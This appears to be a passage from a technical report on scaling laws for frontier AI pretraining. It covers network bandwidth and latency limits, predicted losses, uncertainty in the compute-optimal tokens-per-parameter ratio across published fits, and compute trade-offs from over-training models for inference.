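### Whether networks could carry such runs

Epoch AI used the same two equations to find out how large a training run could get before communication between chips became too slow, both within a data centre and between data centres.

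When several data centres share a run, each processes part of the batch, and they must combine their parameter updates before the next step. Suppose an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre joins the main data centre hubs of the United States. A signal takes 55 milliseconds to go round the loop, and combining the updates takes two trips, or 110 milliseconds. A 300-day run then has time for at most about 240 million steps, or 1.4e16 tokens at 60 million tokens per step. The Chinchilla rule in terms of tokens is C = 0.3D², so the limit is about 6e31 FLOP, more than 100 times the largest budget considered here. In the 1e29 run, these delays would add up to 12 days.

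The amount of data each link must carry is a tighter limit. In the standard method of combining corrections, each link carries about two numbers per parameter at every step. For a model with 16 trillion parameters and 8-bit numbers, that is 256 trillion bits. One network switch available in 2024 handles 51.2 trillion bits per second, so each exchange would take about 5 seconds. A 300-day run could then fit in about 5 million steps, or roughly 300 trillion tokens, which is close to the 320 trillion the Chinchilla rule gives for a model of that size. Sixteen trillion parameters is therefore about the largest model that a run could train to the Chinchilla ratio over such a link in 300 days. The run would use 3e28 FLOP.

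Running this calculation backwards gives the link speed that each of the projected runs would need to finish in nine months:

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Steps (millions) | Seconds per step | Link speed needed (terabits per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 1.0 | 24 | 2 |
| 1e28 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 19 |
| 1e29 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 200 |
| 2e29 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 410 |

A single 51.2-terabit switch is enough for the 1e28 run, and the 1e29 run needs four. Epoch AI thought that 8 to 32 switches for each pair of data centres was achievable. It also thought that, with faster switches, links in 2030 could carry 4,000 to 20,000 terabits per second, which would allow runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP. The calculation is generous in assuming that the chips can keep working while the corrections travel.

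The bandwidth result hardly depends on the assumed 20 tokens per parameter. The number of exchanges is proportional to D and the size of each to N, so the total traffic is proportional to ND, which is C/6 at any ratio. A developer that trained a smaller model on more tokens would send smaller corrections more often.

Inside a data centre, the problem is delay. Under the assumptions used for Colossus 2, a nine-month run of 1e29 FLOP would need about 5.4 million H100s using 8-bit arithmetic. A batch of 60 million tokens gives each H100 about 11 tokens per step, but it needs about 330 at a time to avoid spending longer reading parameters from memory than calculating with them. To reach that number, around 30 chips can work on the same tokens, each holding part of every matrix, but they then have to exchange partial results after each multiplication.

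These exchanges are short but numerous. Each layer of the model involves four multiplications in a row, and each training step goes through the layer forwards and backwards, for a total of eight multiplications per layer. Epoch AI put the minimum time within one server at 13.7 microseconds per multiplication, or 110 microseconds per layer. In an example with 300 million H100s spread over many servers, the minimum was about 400 microseconds per layer.

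If the number of layers grows as the cube root of the parameter count, starting from Chinchilla's 80, a model with 29 trillion parameters might have 600 layers. At 400 microseconds per layer, the delays would take 0.24 of the 2.4 seconds available for each step. They would fill the whole nine months only at around 3e30 FLOP, the bottom of Epoch AI's published range for this latency limit.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) give a stricter estimate in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, based on runs of three months instead of nine. They found that, with the technology of the time, moving data between and within chips starts to reduce utilisation significantly above about 1e28 FLOP, and that runs above about 1e31 FLOP are infeasible even at low utilisation. Specialised high-bandwidth connections between servers, which already existed, would raise the first limit to about 1e30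 FLOP. Larger batches and models with fewer but wider layers would also help, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that both may be hard to achieve.

Communication doesn't rule out any of the runs in the table, but it could make the largest ones less efficient. A forecaster who assumes 40% utilisation for a three-month run of 1e29 FLOP is also assuming that the developer has bought the faster connections.

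### The predicted loss

The loss formula, with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, also gives a predicted loss for each model. For the 1e27 model, the parameter term (A/N^α) is 0.0224 and the token term (B/D^β) is 0.0193. Adding the constant E gives a predicted loss of 1.859. For the 1e29 model, the terms are 0.0100 and 0.0083, and the predicted loss is 1.836. A hundred times the compute lowers the predicted loss by only 0.023, or just over 1%.

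Most of what remains is the constant. The reducible loss falls by more than half, from 0.0416 to 0.0183.

The predicted drop in loss is more reliable than the predicted levels. The constant term has a standard error of 0.03, which is larger than the difference between the two models, but it is the same for both and cancels in the subtraction. The original 2022 constants, before rounding, give losses of 1.767 and 1.730, which are about 0.1 lower, and a drop of 0.037 instead of 0.023. Both sets of constants reflect the text and training methods of 2022, so a developer with better text and methods would get a different loss from the same compute.

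### Why a small drop in loss can matter

A loss of 1.836 instead of 1.859 means that the larger model assigns the correct next token a probability about 2.4% higher, on geometric average. This compounds over a 1,000-token passage, so the larger model assigns the whole passage a probability about 13 billion times higher.

The average also doesn't show which tokens improved. Both models predict many tokens easily, such as the second half of a common word. Suppose they differ only on one token in every hundred, perhaps the result of a calculation or a memorized name. Lowering the average by 0.023 would then require the loss on those tokens to fall by 2.3, which means the probability of the right answer rises tenfold, for example from 5% to 50%. The same drop in average loss, spread evenly over all tokens, might go unnoticed.

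The refitted formula predicts a similar gap between Chinchilla and Gopher, with Chinchilla's loss only 0.026 lower, yet Chinchilla scored 7.6 percentage points higher on MMLU and 10.7 points higher on BIG-bench. Another drop of this size won't necessarily bring the same gain, because the tests and the models' level of ability were different then, and no established formula converts loss into skill. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

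*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. All of that progress took place within a range of about 0.23. Cotra and Denain found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, so a drop of 0.023 on that scale took about a year at the old rate and takes less than two months at the new one. These losses can't be converted into the formula's units, but they show that differences in the second decimal place can be important.

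Later training weakens the connection further. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but points out that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, was also the lead author of the 2020 scaling laws. A Japanese news report on the article, oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), lists losses for several OpenAI models next to their scores on a capability index:

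| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher on the index. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four by 0.026, slightly more than the predicted gap between the 1e27 and 1e29 models, but it scores 12 points below o3. It scores 10 points above GPT-4o, so the better pretraining may well have helped.

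The same thing happens outside OpenAI. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models and estimated that, at a fixed pretraining loss, their scores on a similar index rose about 52% as fast as those of the best open models (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). A model trained with 1e29 FLOP in 2030 would therefore probably differ from a 1e27 model of 2027 by much more than its extra pretraining, because its developer would also have had three more years to improve everything done after pretraining.

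## Choosing the tokens-per-parameter ratio far beyond the tested range

The figure of 9.1 trillion parameters for a run of 1e28 FLOP assumes 20 tokens per parameter. Researchers measured that ratio in fixed-compute experiments that stopped at 3e21 FLOP, so the projection extrapolates by a factor of about 3.3 million in compute. The Chinchilla model, trained at an intermediate 5.9e23 FLOP, is only a weak check on this extrapolation.

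Over that distance, the scaling exponents matter more than the starting value. Because the exponents for parameters (a) and tokens (b) add up to 1, the ratio changes with compute as

$$\frac{D}{N} \propto C^{\,b-a} = C^{\,2b-1}$$

A ratio of 20 tokens per parameter at 3e21 FLOP becomes 27 at 1e28 FLOP if b is 0.51 instead of 0.50, 66 if b is 0.54, and 6 if b is 0.46. Each increase of 0.01 in b multiplies the ratio at 1e28 FLOP by 1.35.

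### How far the 2022 estimates diverge

Hoffmann and colleagues published projections from their three methods, which gave b as 0.50 (lowest points of the training curves), 0.51 (fixed compute) and 0.54 (fitted loss formula). The table shows each method's estimate of the optimal token count for a given model size.

| Parameters | Training curves | Fixed compute | Fitted formula |
|---|---|---|---|
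| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 220 billion | 410 billion |
| 1 trillion | 21 trillion | 27 trillion | 94 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 216 trillion | 292 trillion | 1,425 trillion |

The methods' estimates agree to within 20% at 400 million parameters, well inside the tested range, but at 10 trillion parameters the highest estimate is almost seven times the lowest.

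Each row compares models of equal size, which need different amounts of compute, but a forecaster usually has a fixed compute budget. Scaling the last row down to 1e28 FLOP with each method's own exponents gives 8.8 trillion parameters and 190 trillion tokens for the training curves, 7.6 trillion and 220 trillion for fixed compute, and 3.7 trillion and 450 trillion for the formula.

Each method's own estimate is also uncertain. For the fixed-compute method, the 10th and 90th percentiles of b are 0.483 and 0.529. If the ratio is 20 tokens per parameter at 3e21 FLOP, those values give ratios of 12 and 48 at 1e28 FLOP.

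### The error in the fitted formula

Besiroglu and colleagues traced the 1,425 trillion figure to a fault in the fitting. They rebuilt the data from a scatter plot in the 2022 paper by converting the plot to a vector format, then reading each run's model size and compute from the position of its dot and its loss from the dot's colour. The colour scale had only 256 shades, which limits the accuracy of each loss to about 0.01. They recovered 245 of the 400 or more runs and left out five with unusually high losses, all of which used fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter.

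The published formula fitted these points badly for two reasons. Hoffmann's team rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in print, which inflates the token penalty by about 13% for a run on 100 billion tokens. More seriously, their fitting program averaged the errors over all the runs instead of adding them up, which gave a value so small that the program stopped before it reached the best fit. Hoffmann's team confirmed this. The early stop also explains why they reported such a narrow range for a, 0.454 to 0.455, which would have required about 600,000 training runs to establish.

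At Chinchilla's scale, the faulty formula gives an optimal ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, but the team trained Chinchilla on 20. The refit gives about 20, so a forecaster can ignore the 1,425 trillion figure.

The refit is still imprecise far from the data. It estimates a at 0.513, which gives 10.8 trillion parameters and 155 trillion tokens at 1e28 FLOP, or 14 tokens per parameter. Changing a by one standard error, about 0.02, raises or lowers that ratio by a factor of 1.8. Besiroglu and colleagues concluded that their fit is consistent with ratios from 4 to 40 for runs of 1e26 FLOP or more.

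The relationship between compute and the best model size may also not be a straight line on a logarithmic plot. In an appendix, Hoffmann and colleagues split the best points from their training curves into thirds by compute, fitted a line to each, and found that the best model size grew more slowly at larger budgets. They did not correct for this bend, but noted that the best models for very large budgets might be even smaller than they projected. The ratio at 1e28 FLOP would then be above 20 tokens per parameter, whereas the refit puts it below 20.

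### Llama 3 and DeepSeek

Later experiments by other developers have not settled whether the ratio rises or falls with compute. Meta repeated the fixed-compute method for Llama 3 with budgets from 6e18 to 1e22 FLOP and found b = 0.53. Extrapolated to Meta's planned 3.8e25 FLOP, the fit gave a model of 402 billion parameters trained on 16.55 trillion tokens, or 41 tokens per parameter. Meta chose 405 billion parameters.

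DeepSeek found b = 0.47 using budgets of up to 3e20 FLOP. Nesov calculated in *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)* that this value gives 12 tokens per parameter at 4e25 FLOP, less than a third of Meta's figure.

Both fits can be extended to the largest run considered here. Llama 3's ratio grows as C^0.06 and DeepSeek's shrinks as C^−0.06.

| Fit | Ratio at 3e21 | Ratio at 1e28 | Ratio at 1e29 | Parameters at 1e29 (trillions) | Tokens at 1e29 (trillions) |
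|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 23 | 57 | 66 | 16 | 1,050 |
| Chinchilla rule | 20 | 20 | 20 | 29 | 577 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 21 | 14 | 14 | 35 | 476 |
| DeepSeek | 20 | 9 | 7.5 | 47 | 350 |

The ratios all nearly agree at 3e21 FLOP, where there were experiments. By 1e29 FLOP, Llama 3's ratio is almost nine times DeepSeek's, a larger gap than a reader might expect from the exponents alone (0.53 and 0.47).

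Nesov's essay also covers a plot from the AI company Imbue, in which the best ratio rises from 12 to 28 over a hundredfold increase in compute. That corresponds to b of about 0.59 and would give 154 tokens per parameter at 4e25 FLOP. From all these fits, Nesov concluded that the best ratio at high compute could be anywhere from 20 to 200. Nesov then used a ratio of 60 for a run of 7e27 FLOP, which 500,000 Nvidia B200 chips could complete in six months. That gives 4.4 trillion active parameters and 260 trillion tokens, compared with 7.6 trillion parameters and 153 trillion tokens under the Chinchilla rule.

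The range of 20 to 200 tokens per parameter seems too high at both ends. Its lower end is above the essay's figure of 12 for DeepSeek. Its upper end depends on Imbue's plot, which covers only two orders of magnitude, and the trend would have to hold for four more to reach 4e25 FLOP. The choice of 60 is close to the Llama 3 fit, which gives 56 at 7e27 FLOP, so it depends on how reliable that fit is.

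### Why careful experiments disagree

Most mistakes affect small models more than large ones, which changes the slope of the trend. A mistake that affected every run equally would do little harm to the exponents. Porian and colleagues showed the uneven effect in their reproduction of Kaplan's law. Leaving out the last layer understated the compute of their larger models by about 10% and that of their smallest by about 90%. The warm-up took 1.57 billion tokens whatever the model's size, so the small models reached their best token count before it ended. With batches of half a million tokens, the small models also got only a few hundred updates.

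With all these faults, the best ratio in their experiments on one web dataset fell from 1,536 tokens per parameter at low compute to 8 at high compute. After the corrections, it stayed between 14 and 16. The corrected law also predicts a model within 15% of Chinchilla's size at Chinchilla's compute, which is more than 20,000 times the largest budget used to fit the law. This gives some reassurance about extrapolating, although Chinchilla's size was itself an estimate of the optimum. Such flaws might also explain part of the bend that Hoffmann's team noticed, because they distort the smallest runs and matter less as models grow.

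The fitting method can also introduce bias. In the fixed-compute method, researchers estimate the lowest point of each U-shaped loss curve by fitting a parabola, which is symmetric, but the real curve is symmetric only if α and β are equal. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested the method on noise-free artificial data with a known optimum. The parabolas recovered the optimum exactly when the exponents were equal, but misestimated the best model size by up to 4% with the published Chinchilla exponents. The error was the same factor at every budget, so the scaling exponents stayed correct.

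Choosing the wrong range of model sizes caused larger errors. Researchers have to guess where the minimum will be before they train anything, and a guess too far to one side shifts the fitted parabola in the same direction. If the guesses get worse as budgets rise, the error grows too, and the scaling exponents are wrong. Czech and colleagues saw signs of this in the published curves for Chinchilla, Llama 3 and DeepSeek.

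They then recovered the Llama 3 data points from Meta's plot and fitted the loss formula to them directly. The parabolas had overestimated the best token count at 3.8e25 FLOP by about 60%. With compute fixed, 60% too many tokens means a model that is 1.6 times too small, so the ratio is too high by a factor of 1.6 squared, or about 2.6. The corrected optimum is about 640 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, or 16 tokens per parameter instead of 41. The refitted α and β are nearly equal, so the ratio would be only about 17 at 1e28 FLOP.

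This removes most of the support for a ratio near 60, though the size of the correction is uncertain. Czech and colleagues estimate that Meta's misallocation cost $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from about $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

Direct fitting does not completely solve the problem. To check their software, the same team fitted the formula to the reconstructed Chinchilla runs below 1e21 FLOP and got a = 0.57, whereas Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.51 from nearly the same data. Extrapolated to 1e28 FLOP, the team's constants give fewer than 2 tokens per parameter. Nobody has proposed using them at that scale, but the result shows how little the small runs constrain the ratio there.

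#### Counting parameters and choosing models

Even the parameter counts in the Chinchilla experiments are ambiguous. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, recalculated them from the published dimensions of the 50 models. For every model, a standard formula gave a different count from the reported one, by as much as 15.2%. The discrepancy had little effect on the best ratio, which stayed near 20 tokens per parameter whether they used the reported counts, the standard formula, or a modified formula that matched the reported counts better. The ratio fell by between 0.6 and 1.2 tokens per parameter for each tenfold increase in compute.

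They also deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by a constant changed the level of the ratio but left its trend flat. Adding a constant to every count made the trend slope, because an error of 10 million parameters is large for a 42-million-parameter model but negligible for a 16-billion-parameter one. Leaving out the embeddings has a similar effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues concluded that developers can still rely on the Chinchilla results. That is a fair conclusion about errors in the parameter counts, but all their tests reuse the same training runs, so the tests can't detect a problem shared by all the runs or a change in the trend beyond the range the runs cover.

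Model shape is one thing those runs hardly varied. Most researchers make their models deeper and wider together, in a fixed proportion. McLeish, Kirchenbauer and colleagues, in *Gemstones*, trained 22 models of 50 million to 2 billion parameters with between 3 and 80 layers, and saved more than 4,000 checkpoints (copies of a model at different points in its training). They then fitted scaling laws to different selections of checkpoints:

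| Checkpoints used | Parameter exponent (a) |
|---|---|
| All | 0.46 |
| First 100 billion tokens only | 0.50 |
| Runs with half the learning rate | 0.51 |
| Runs with the learning rate lowered to zero at the end | 0.60 |
| After 120 billion tokens only | 0.80 |

The last row is an extreme case. Even the largest of these models had seen at least 60 tokens per parameter by then, so those checkpoints contain little information about an optimum near 20. Over the first 100 billion tokens, the best ratio was nearly constant and slightly higher than Chinchilla's. But when McLeish and colleagues fitted the loss formula to only five models from the Chinchilla data, the exponent a rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Starting from 20 tokens per parameter at 3e21 FLOP, an exponent of 0.61 would give less than one at 1e28.

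The ratio also depends on the choice of formula. *Neural Scaling Universality* fixes the loss exponents and gets a constant ratio of 21.3 ± 0.5 from the Farseer runs. *Skaling* adds a term for the interaction between parameters and tokens, which makes the ratio fall with compute, roughly as C^−0.14. One order of magnitude beyond the data, its recommendation differs about tenfold from the recommendation without that term. The exponents fitted to another set of runs would make the ratio rise with compute instead.

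#### The training data

Some of the disagreement may be real, since the optimum can depend on the training text. DeepSeek found b = 0.55 on an early version of its own dataset, 0.48 on a later version and 0.42 on OpenWebText2, a collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. It attributed the low value for OpenWebText2 to higher quality, reasoning that better text justifies a larger model. Porian and colleagues doubt this. They found b = 0.48 on OpenWebText2, close to an even split. Because the collection is small, they suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated the data.

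There is better evidence that data changes the level of the ratio. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports best ratios of about 10 to 12 tokens per parameter on two large pools of filtered web text. The ratio showed no trend with compute and hardly depended on how the researchers selected text from the pools. At a ratio of 11, a run of 1e28 FLOP would train a 12-trillion-parameter model on 135 trillion tokens.

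Computer code seems to need a much higher ratio. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) compares three models trained on code with 5.36e21 FLOP each, at 20, 150 and 424 tokens per parameter. The model at 150 had the lowest loss, and the one at 20 was clearly worse. This is consistent with the finding by Hoffmann's team that, on GitHub code, parameters and tokens should grow at nearly the same rate as compute increases. Equal growth keeps the ratio constant, whether it is 20 or 150.

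Frontier developers train on a mixture of filtered text, code and other material in unpublished proportions. Better filtering should lower the best ratio and more code should raise it, but public experiments don't show which effect is larger in such a mixture.

### What a wrong ratio costs

The refitted loss formula gives the price of choosing the wrong ratio. At the optimum, the penalty for limited size makes up 51% of the reducible loss and the penalty for limited training makes up 49%. Suppose a developer makes the model k times too small and spends the same compute on k times as many tokens. The size penalty grows by k^α and the training penalty shrinks by k^β, so the reducible loss is multiplied by

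$$f(k) = 0.513\,k^{0.348} + 0.487\,k^{-0.366}$$

For a model one-third the optimal size, f is 1.077, so the reducible loss is 7.7% higher than at the optimal size. At 1e28 FLOP, this raises the total loss by only 0.002, but offsetting that increase would take a nontrivial amount of compute.

With the best split, the reducible loss falls as C^−0.178. A smaller run with the best split would therefore reach the same loss with a fraction of the compute equal to

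$$1.077^{-1/0.178} \approx 0.66$$

The developer has wasted about a third of the compute budget. For a 1e28 FLOP run, that is 3.4e27 FLOP, almost seven times the training compute of Grok 4.

| Model too small or too large by | Ratio wrong by | Compute wasted |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 2 times | 4% |
| 1.7 times | 3 times | 10% |
| 2 times | 4 times | 16% |
| 3 times | 9 times | 34% |

With fixed compute, a larger model must train on fewer tokens, so the tokens-per-parameter ratio changes by the square of the error in model size. A model that is too large wastes nearly as much compute as one that is too small by the same factor, and under this formula the waste doesn't depend on the budget. According to the refit, a model 1.6 times too small wastes 7.5% of the compute, close to the 6.5% that Czech and colleagues calculated for Llama 3 from Meta's own data.

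Small errors in the ratio therefore waste little compute. If the refit is right and the best ratio at 1e28 FLOP is 14, using 20 wastes only about 1%.

### Which ratio to use

The best single choice is still 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a review from October 2026, describes this number as a calibration based on real compute-optimal runs, since it doesn't follow cleanly from the fitted coefficients. The more reliable estimates for general text at 1e28 FLOP fall on both sides of 20: about 9 from DeepSeek, 10 to 12 from filtered web text, 14 from the refit, 17 from the corrected Llama 3 data, and 22 and 29 from the two sound methods of 2022. More of these are below 20 than above, but the bend in the Chinchilla data and the share of code in modern training sets both suggest a higher ratio.

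A forecaster should give a range of about 8 to 60 tokens per parameter along with the chosen ratio. The lower end covers DeepSeek's fit at 1e28 FLOP, and the upper end covers Meta's original fit and Nesov's projection. The range is narrower than the full spread of published fits because it leaves out the most extreme values, which come from a faulty program, small subsets of runs, or models trained only on code.

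| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 8 tokens per parameter | 20 tokens per parameter | 60 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 4.6 trillion parameters, 37 trillion tokens | 2.9 trillion parameters, 58 trillion tokens | 1.7 trillion parameters, 100 trillion tokens |
| 1e28 | 14 trillion parameters, 115 trillion tokens | 9.1 trillion parameters, 183 trillion tokens | 5.3 trillion parameters, 316 trillion tokens |
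| 1e29 | 46 trillion parameters, 365 trillion tokens | 29 trillion parameters, 577 trillion tokens | 17 trillion parameters, 1,000 trillion tokens |

If the true optimum is at either end of this range, a developer who used 20 tokens per parameter would waste no more than about 10% of the compute. The choice matters more for predicting parameter and token counts, which could still be off by a factor of 1.6 to 1.7. The range covers only compute-optimal training of a dense model on fresh data. Over-training, sparsity and repeated data can each move the ratio outside it.

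## Adjusting for over-training

Training on about 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given amount of pretraining compute, but it doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterward. Running a model takes about 2N FLOP per token, a third of what training takes. For the 9.1-trillion-parameter model in the 1e28 FLOP example, that is about 18 trillion FLOP per token. Once the model has processed 548 trillion tokens for users, three times as many as it trained on, running it has used as much compute as pretraining did. A smaller model trained on more tokens could do the same work with less total compute.

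A developer can over-train a model by keeping its training budget fixed and accepting slightly lower quality, or by keeping quality fixed and paying for more training. Forecasts often confuse these two options, which give very different parameter and token counts.

### Over-training with the same compute

A fixed training budget fixes the product of parameters and tokens. Raising the tokens-per-parameter ratio by a factor r therefore divides the parameters by √r and multiplies the tokens by √r:

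$$N = \sqrt{\frac{C}{120\,r}}, \qquad D = 20\,r\,N$$

Fivefold over-training makes the model only 2.2 times smaller. Each cell below gives parameters and then tokens, both in trillions.

| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 5 | r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e27 | 2.9 and 58 | 2.0 and 82 | 1.3 and 129 | 0.9 and 183 |
| 3e27 | 5.0 and 100 | 3.5 and 141 | 2.2 and 224 | 1.6 and 316 |
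| 1e28 | 9.1 and 183 | 6.5 and 258 | 4.1 and 408 | 2.9 and 577 |
| 1e29 | 29 and 577 | 20 and 816 | 13 and 1,291 | 9.1 and 1,826 |

Over-training leads to a higher loss than a compute-optimal run with the same budget. If 20 tokens per parameter is the true optimum, the loss formula as refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues puts the wasted compute at about 20% for r = 5 and 37% for r = 10. At r = 10, a 1e28 FLOP run would reach only the loss of a compute-optimal run of 6.3e27 FLOP. If budgets quadruple every year, the developer makes up the difference in about two months for r = 5 and four months for r = 10. Over-training also reduces the compute needed to serve each token, by a factor of 2.2 for r = 5 and 3.2 for r = 10, for as long as the model is in use.

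### Over-training with the same loss

If the smaller model has to be just as good, the training budget must rise. The refitted formula shows by how much. With the size and training penalties written as shares of the original reducible loss, a model s times smaller than the optimum, trained on m times as many tokens, has the same loss if

$$0.513\,s^{0.348} + 0.487\,m^{-0.366} = 1$$

Shrinking the model to a third of its size raises the size penalty from 0.513 to 0.751 of the original reducible loss. To keep the loss the same, the training penalty must fall to 0.249, about half of what it was, which takes about 6.3 times as many tokens. Because the model has a third of the parameters, training it takes 6.3/3, or about 2.1, times as much compute.

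| Model smaller by | Tokens needed | Training compute needed | Tokens-per-parameter ratio rises by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 1.6 times | 1.07 times | 2.4 times |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 1.3 times | 5 times |
| 3 times | 6.3 times | 2.1 times | 19 times |
| 4 times | 18 times | 4.5 times | 71 times |
| 5 times | 70 times | 14 times | 350 times |
| 6 times | 710 times | 120 times | 4,300 times |

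Halving the model takes little extra training compute, but the extra compute rises steeply with further reductions. When the model is about 6.8 times smaller, the size penalty alone equals the original reducible loss, so no amount of data can compensate. These multiples are the same at every compute budget because the size and data penalties always make up the same shares of the reducible loss at the optimum.

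A rougher rule of thumb is that a model a third of the size needs 9 times the data and 3 times the compute. The difference comes mostly from the starting point. At 1e28 FLOP, the refitted formula's optimum is about 14 tokens per parameter, so a model with 20 is already slightly over-trained. Shrinking the 9.1-trillion-parameter model to a third of its size would take 8.9 times the tokens and 3.0 times the compute, which nearly matches the rule of thumb. The limit on shrinking would be 5.8 times instead of 6.8. The smaller model would have 3 trillion parameters and train on about 1,600 trillion tokens, nearly three times the figure in the table above for tenfold over-training at fixed compute.

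### Counting the tokens served

How small the model should be depends on how much people will use it. Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, turned this into a calculation. They fix the loss the developer wants, estimate the number of tokens S that the model will read and write over its lifetime, and look for the parameters and tokens that minimise the total compute:

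$$6ND + 2NS$$

The solution has to satisfy a condition much like Chinchilla's:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \left(1 + \frac{S}{3D}\right)\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The only new part is the bracket. S/(3D) is the serving compute divided by the training compute (2NS over 6ND), so with no users the condition is the same as for a compute-optimal model. With heavy use, the best model has a larger size penalty and a smaller training penalty. The equations have no general algebraic solution, so Sardana and colleagues solved them numerically. In one case, a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and expects to serve 10 trillion tokens. Training a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data cuts the total compute by 28%. Their absolute token counts are too high because they used the original 2022 constants, which favour too many tokens even before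 any serving.

The next table applies the refitted constants at frontier scale. Each row has the same predicted loss as the model with 9.1 trillion parameters trained on 183 trillion tokens.

| Tokens served | Best parameters (trillions) | Best training tokens (trillions) | Total compute (FLOP) | Total with the 9.1-trillion model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1e14 | 8.7 | 194 | 1.18e28 | 1.18e28 |
| 1e15 | 5.3 | 400 | 2.3e28 | 2.8e28 |
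| 1e16 | 3.2 | 1,390 | 9.0e28 | 1.9e29 |

For a quadrillion (1e15) tokens served, the best model has 5.3 trillion parameters and about 75 training tokens per parameter, 3.8 times the Chinchilla ratio. Training it takes 27% more compute than training the larger Chinchilla-optimal model, but serving it takes 42% less, so the total falls by 18%. For a tenth as many tokens served, over-training saves no compute. A quadrillion tokens is a plausible volume for a flagship model of the late 2020s. Spread over a year, that is 2.7 trillion tokens a day, and serving them all would take about as much compute as Colossus 2 can deliver in 100 days of 8-bit arithmetic.

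Counting FLOP probably understates the advantage of small models. Models generate text one token at a time, which leaves much of the chip idle, and Sardana and colleagues assumed 1% utilisation for generating text against 50% for training. If a model must match the quality of a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla-style model and serve 10 trillion tokens, total FLOP is lowest with 41.6 billion parameters and 7.9 trillion training tokens. The dollar cost is lowest with 21.5 billion parameters and 27 trillion training tokens, which reduces it from $51.5 million to $23.8 million.

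The 1% figure dates from 2022, and serving has since become more efficient. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Serving each token therefore takes less compute relative to training, which favours somewhat larger models unless users respond by running many more tokens.

The method also assumes that the developer can predict demand before training starts, and that two models with the same loss attract the same demand. A smaller model answers faster, so it may well attract more.

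### Whether the formula holds at extreme ratios

Most of the runs behind the Chinchilla formula used fewer than 100 tokens per parameter, but a model that will be heavily used can justify several times that. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating data. Loss kept falling across the whole range, as did errors on tests of knowledge, reading and reasoning. Between 20 and 500 tokens per parameter, loss fell at a similar rate per additional FLOP.

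Only the smallest model reached 10,000 tokens per parameter. No other model went beyond 1,000, the 2.5-billion-parameter model stopped at 500, and the largest was trained only at 20.

Sardana's team took these results as evidence against an earlier suggestion that a model below about 30% of the Chinchilla size can never match the loss of a Chinchilla-sized one, however much data it sees. But a loss that is still falling doesn't show that the small model can catch up. Under the Chinchilla formula, a small model's loss always keeps falling with more data, towards a floor that may lie above the larger model's loss. Testing the suggestion directly means checking whether the small model reaches the larger one's loss. At 10,000 tokens per parameter, the refitted formula predicts that a model will match a compute-optimal one about five times its size.

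Their fits are more informative about how much extra training compute a smaller model needs. When they fitted the loss formula only to runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter, it overestimated how much the longest runs would gain from extra data. Under those constants, a model a third of the optimal size would need about 1.2 times the compute to reach the same loss. With all the runs included, it would need about 1.4 times, still well below the 2.1 from Besiroglu's refit. Under the constants fitted to all the runs, a model could be up to about 22 times smaller than the optimum and still reach that loss, compared with 6.8 times under Besiroglu's constants and about 10 times under the 2022 constants. A forecaster can be fairly confident that halving a model requires little extra training compute, but the exact limit depends on which runs went into the fit. None of the fits described the longest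 runs of the 150-million-parameter model well, so the formula itself may be wrong at such high ratios of tokens to parameters.

### How developers divide their compute

Tokens served are hard to forecast, but the bracket in the condition contains only the ratio of serving compute to pretraining compute, q. For a fixed pretraining budget, the condition simplifies to

$$r = (1+q)^{2/(\alpha+\beta)} \approx (1+q)^{2.8}$$

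where r is relative to the formula's own optimum, about 14 tokens per parameter at 1e28 FLOP. The last column of the table compares the result with the Chinchilla ratio of 20 instead.

| Serving ÷ pretraining compute (q) | Parameters at 1e28 FLOP (trillions) | Tokens (trillions) | Tokens per parameter | Multiple of the Chinchilla ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 177 | 19 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.1 | 274 | 45 | 2.2 |
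| 1 | 4.1 | 408 | 100 | 5 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 720 | 311 | 16 |

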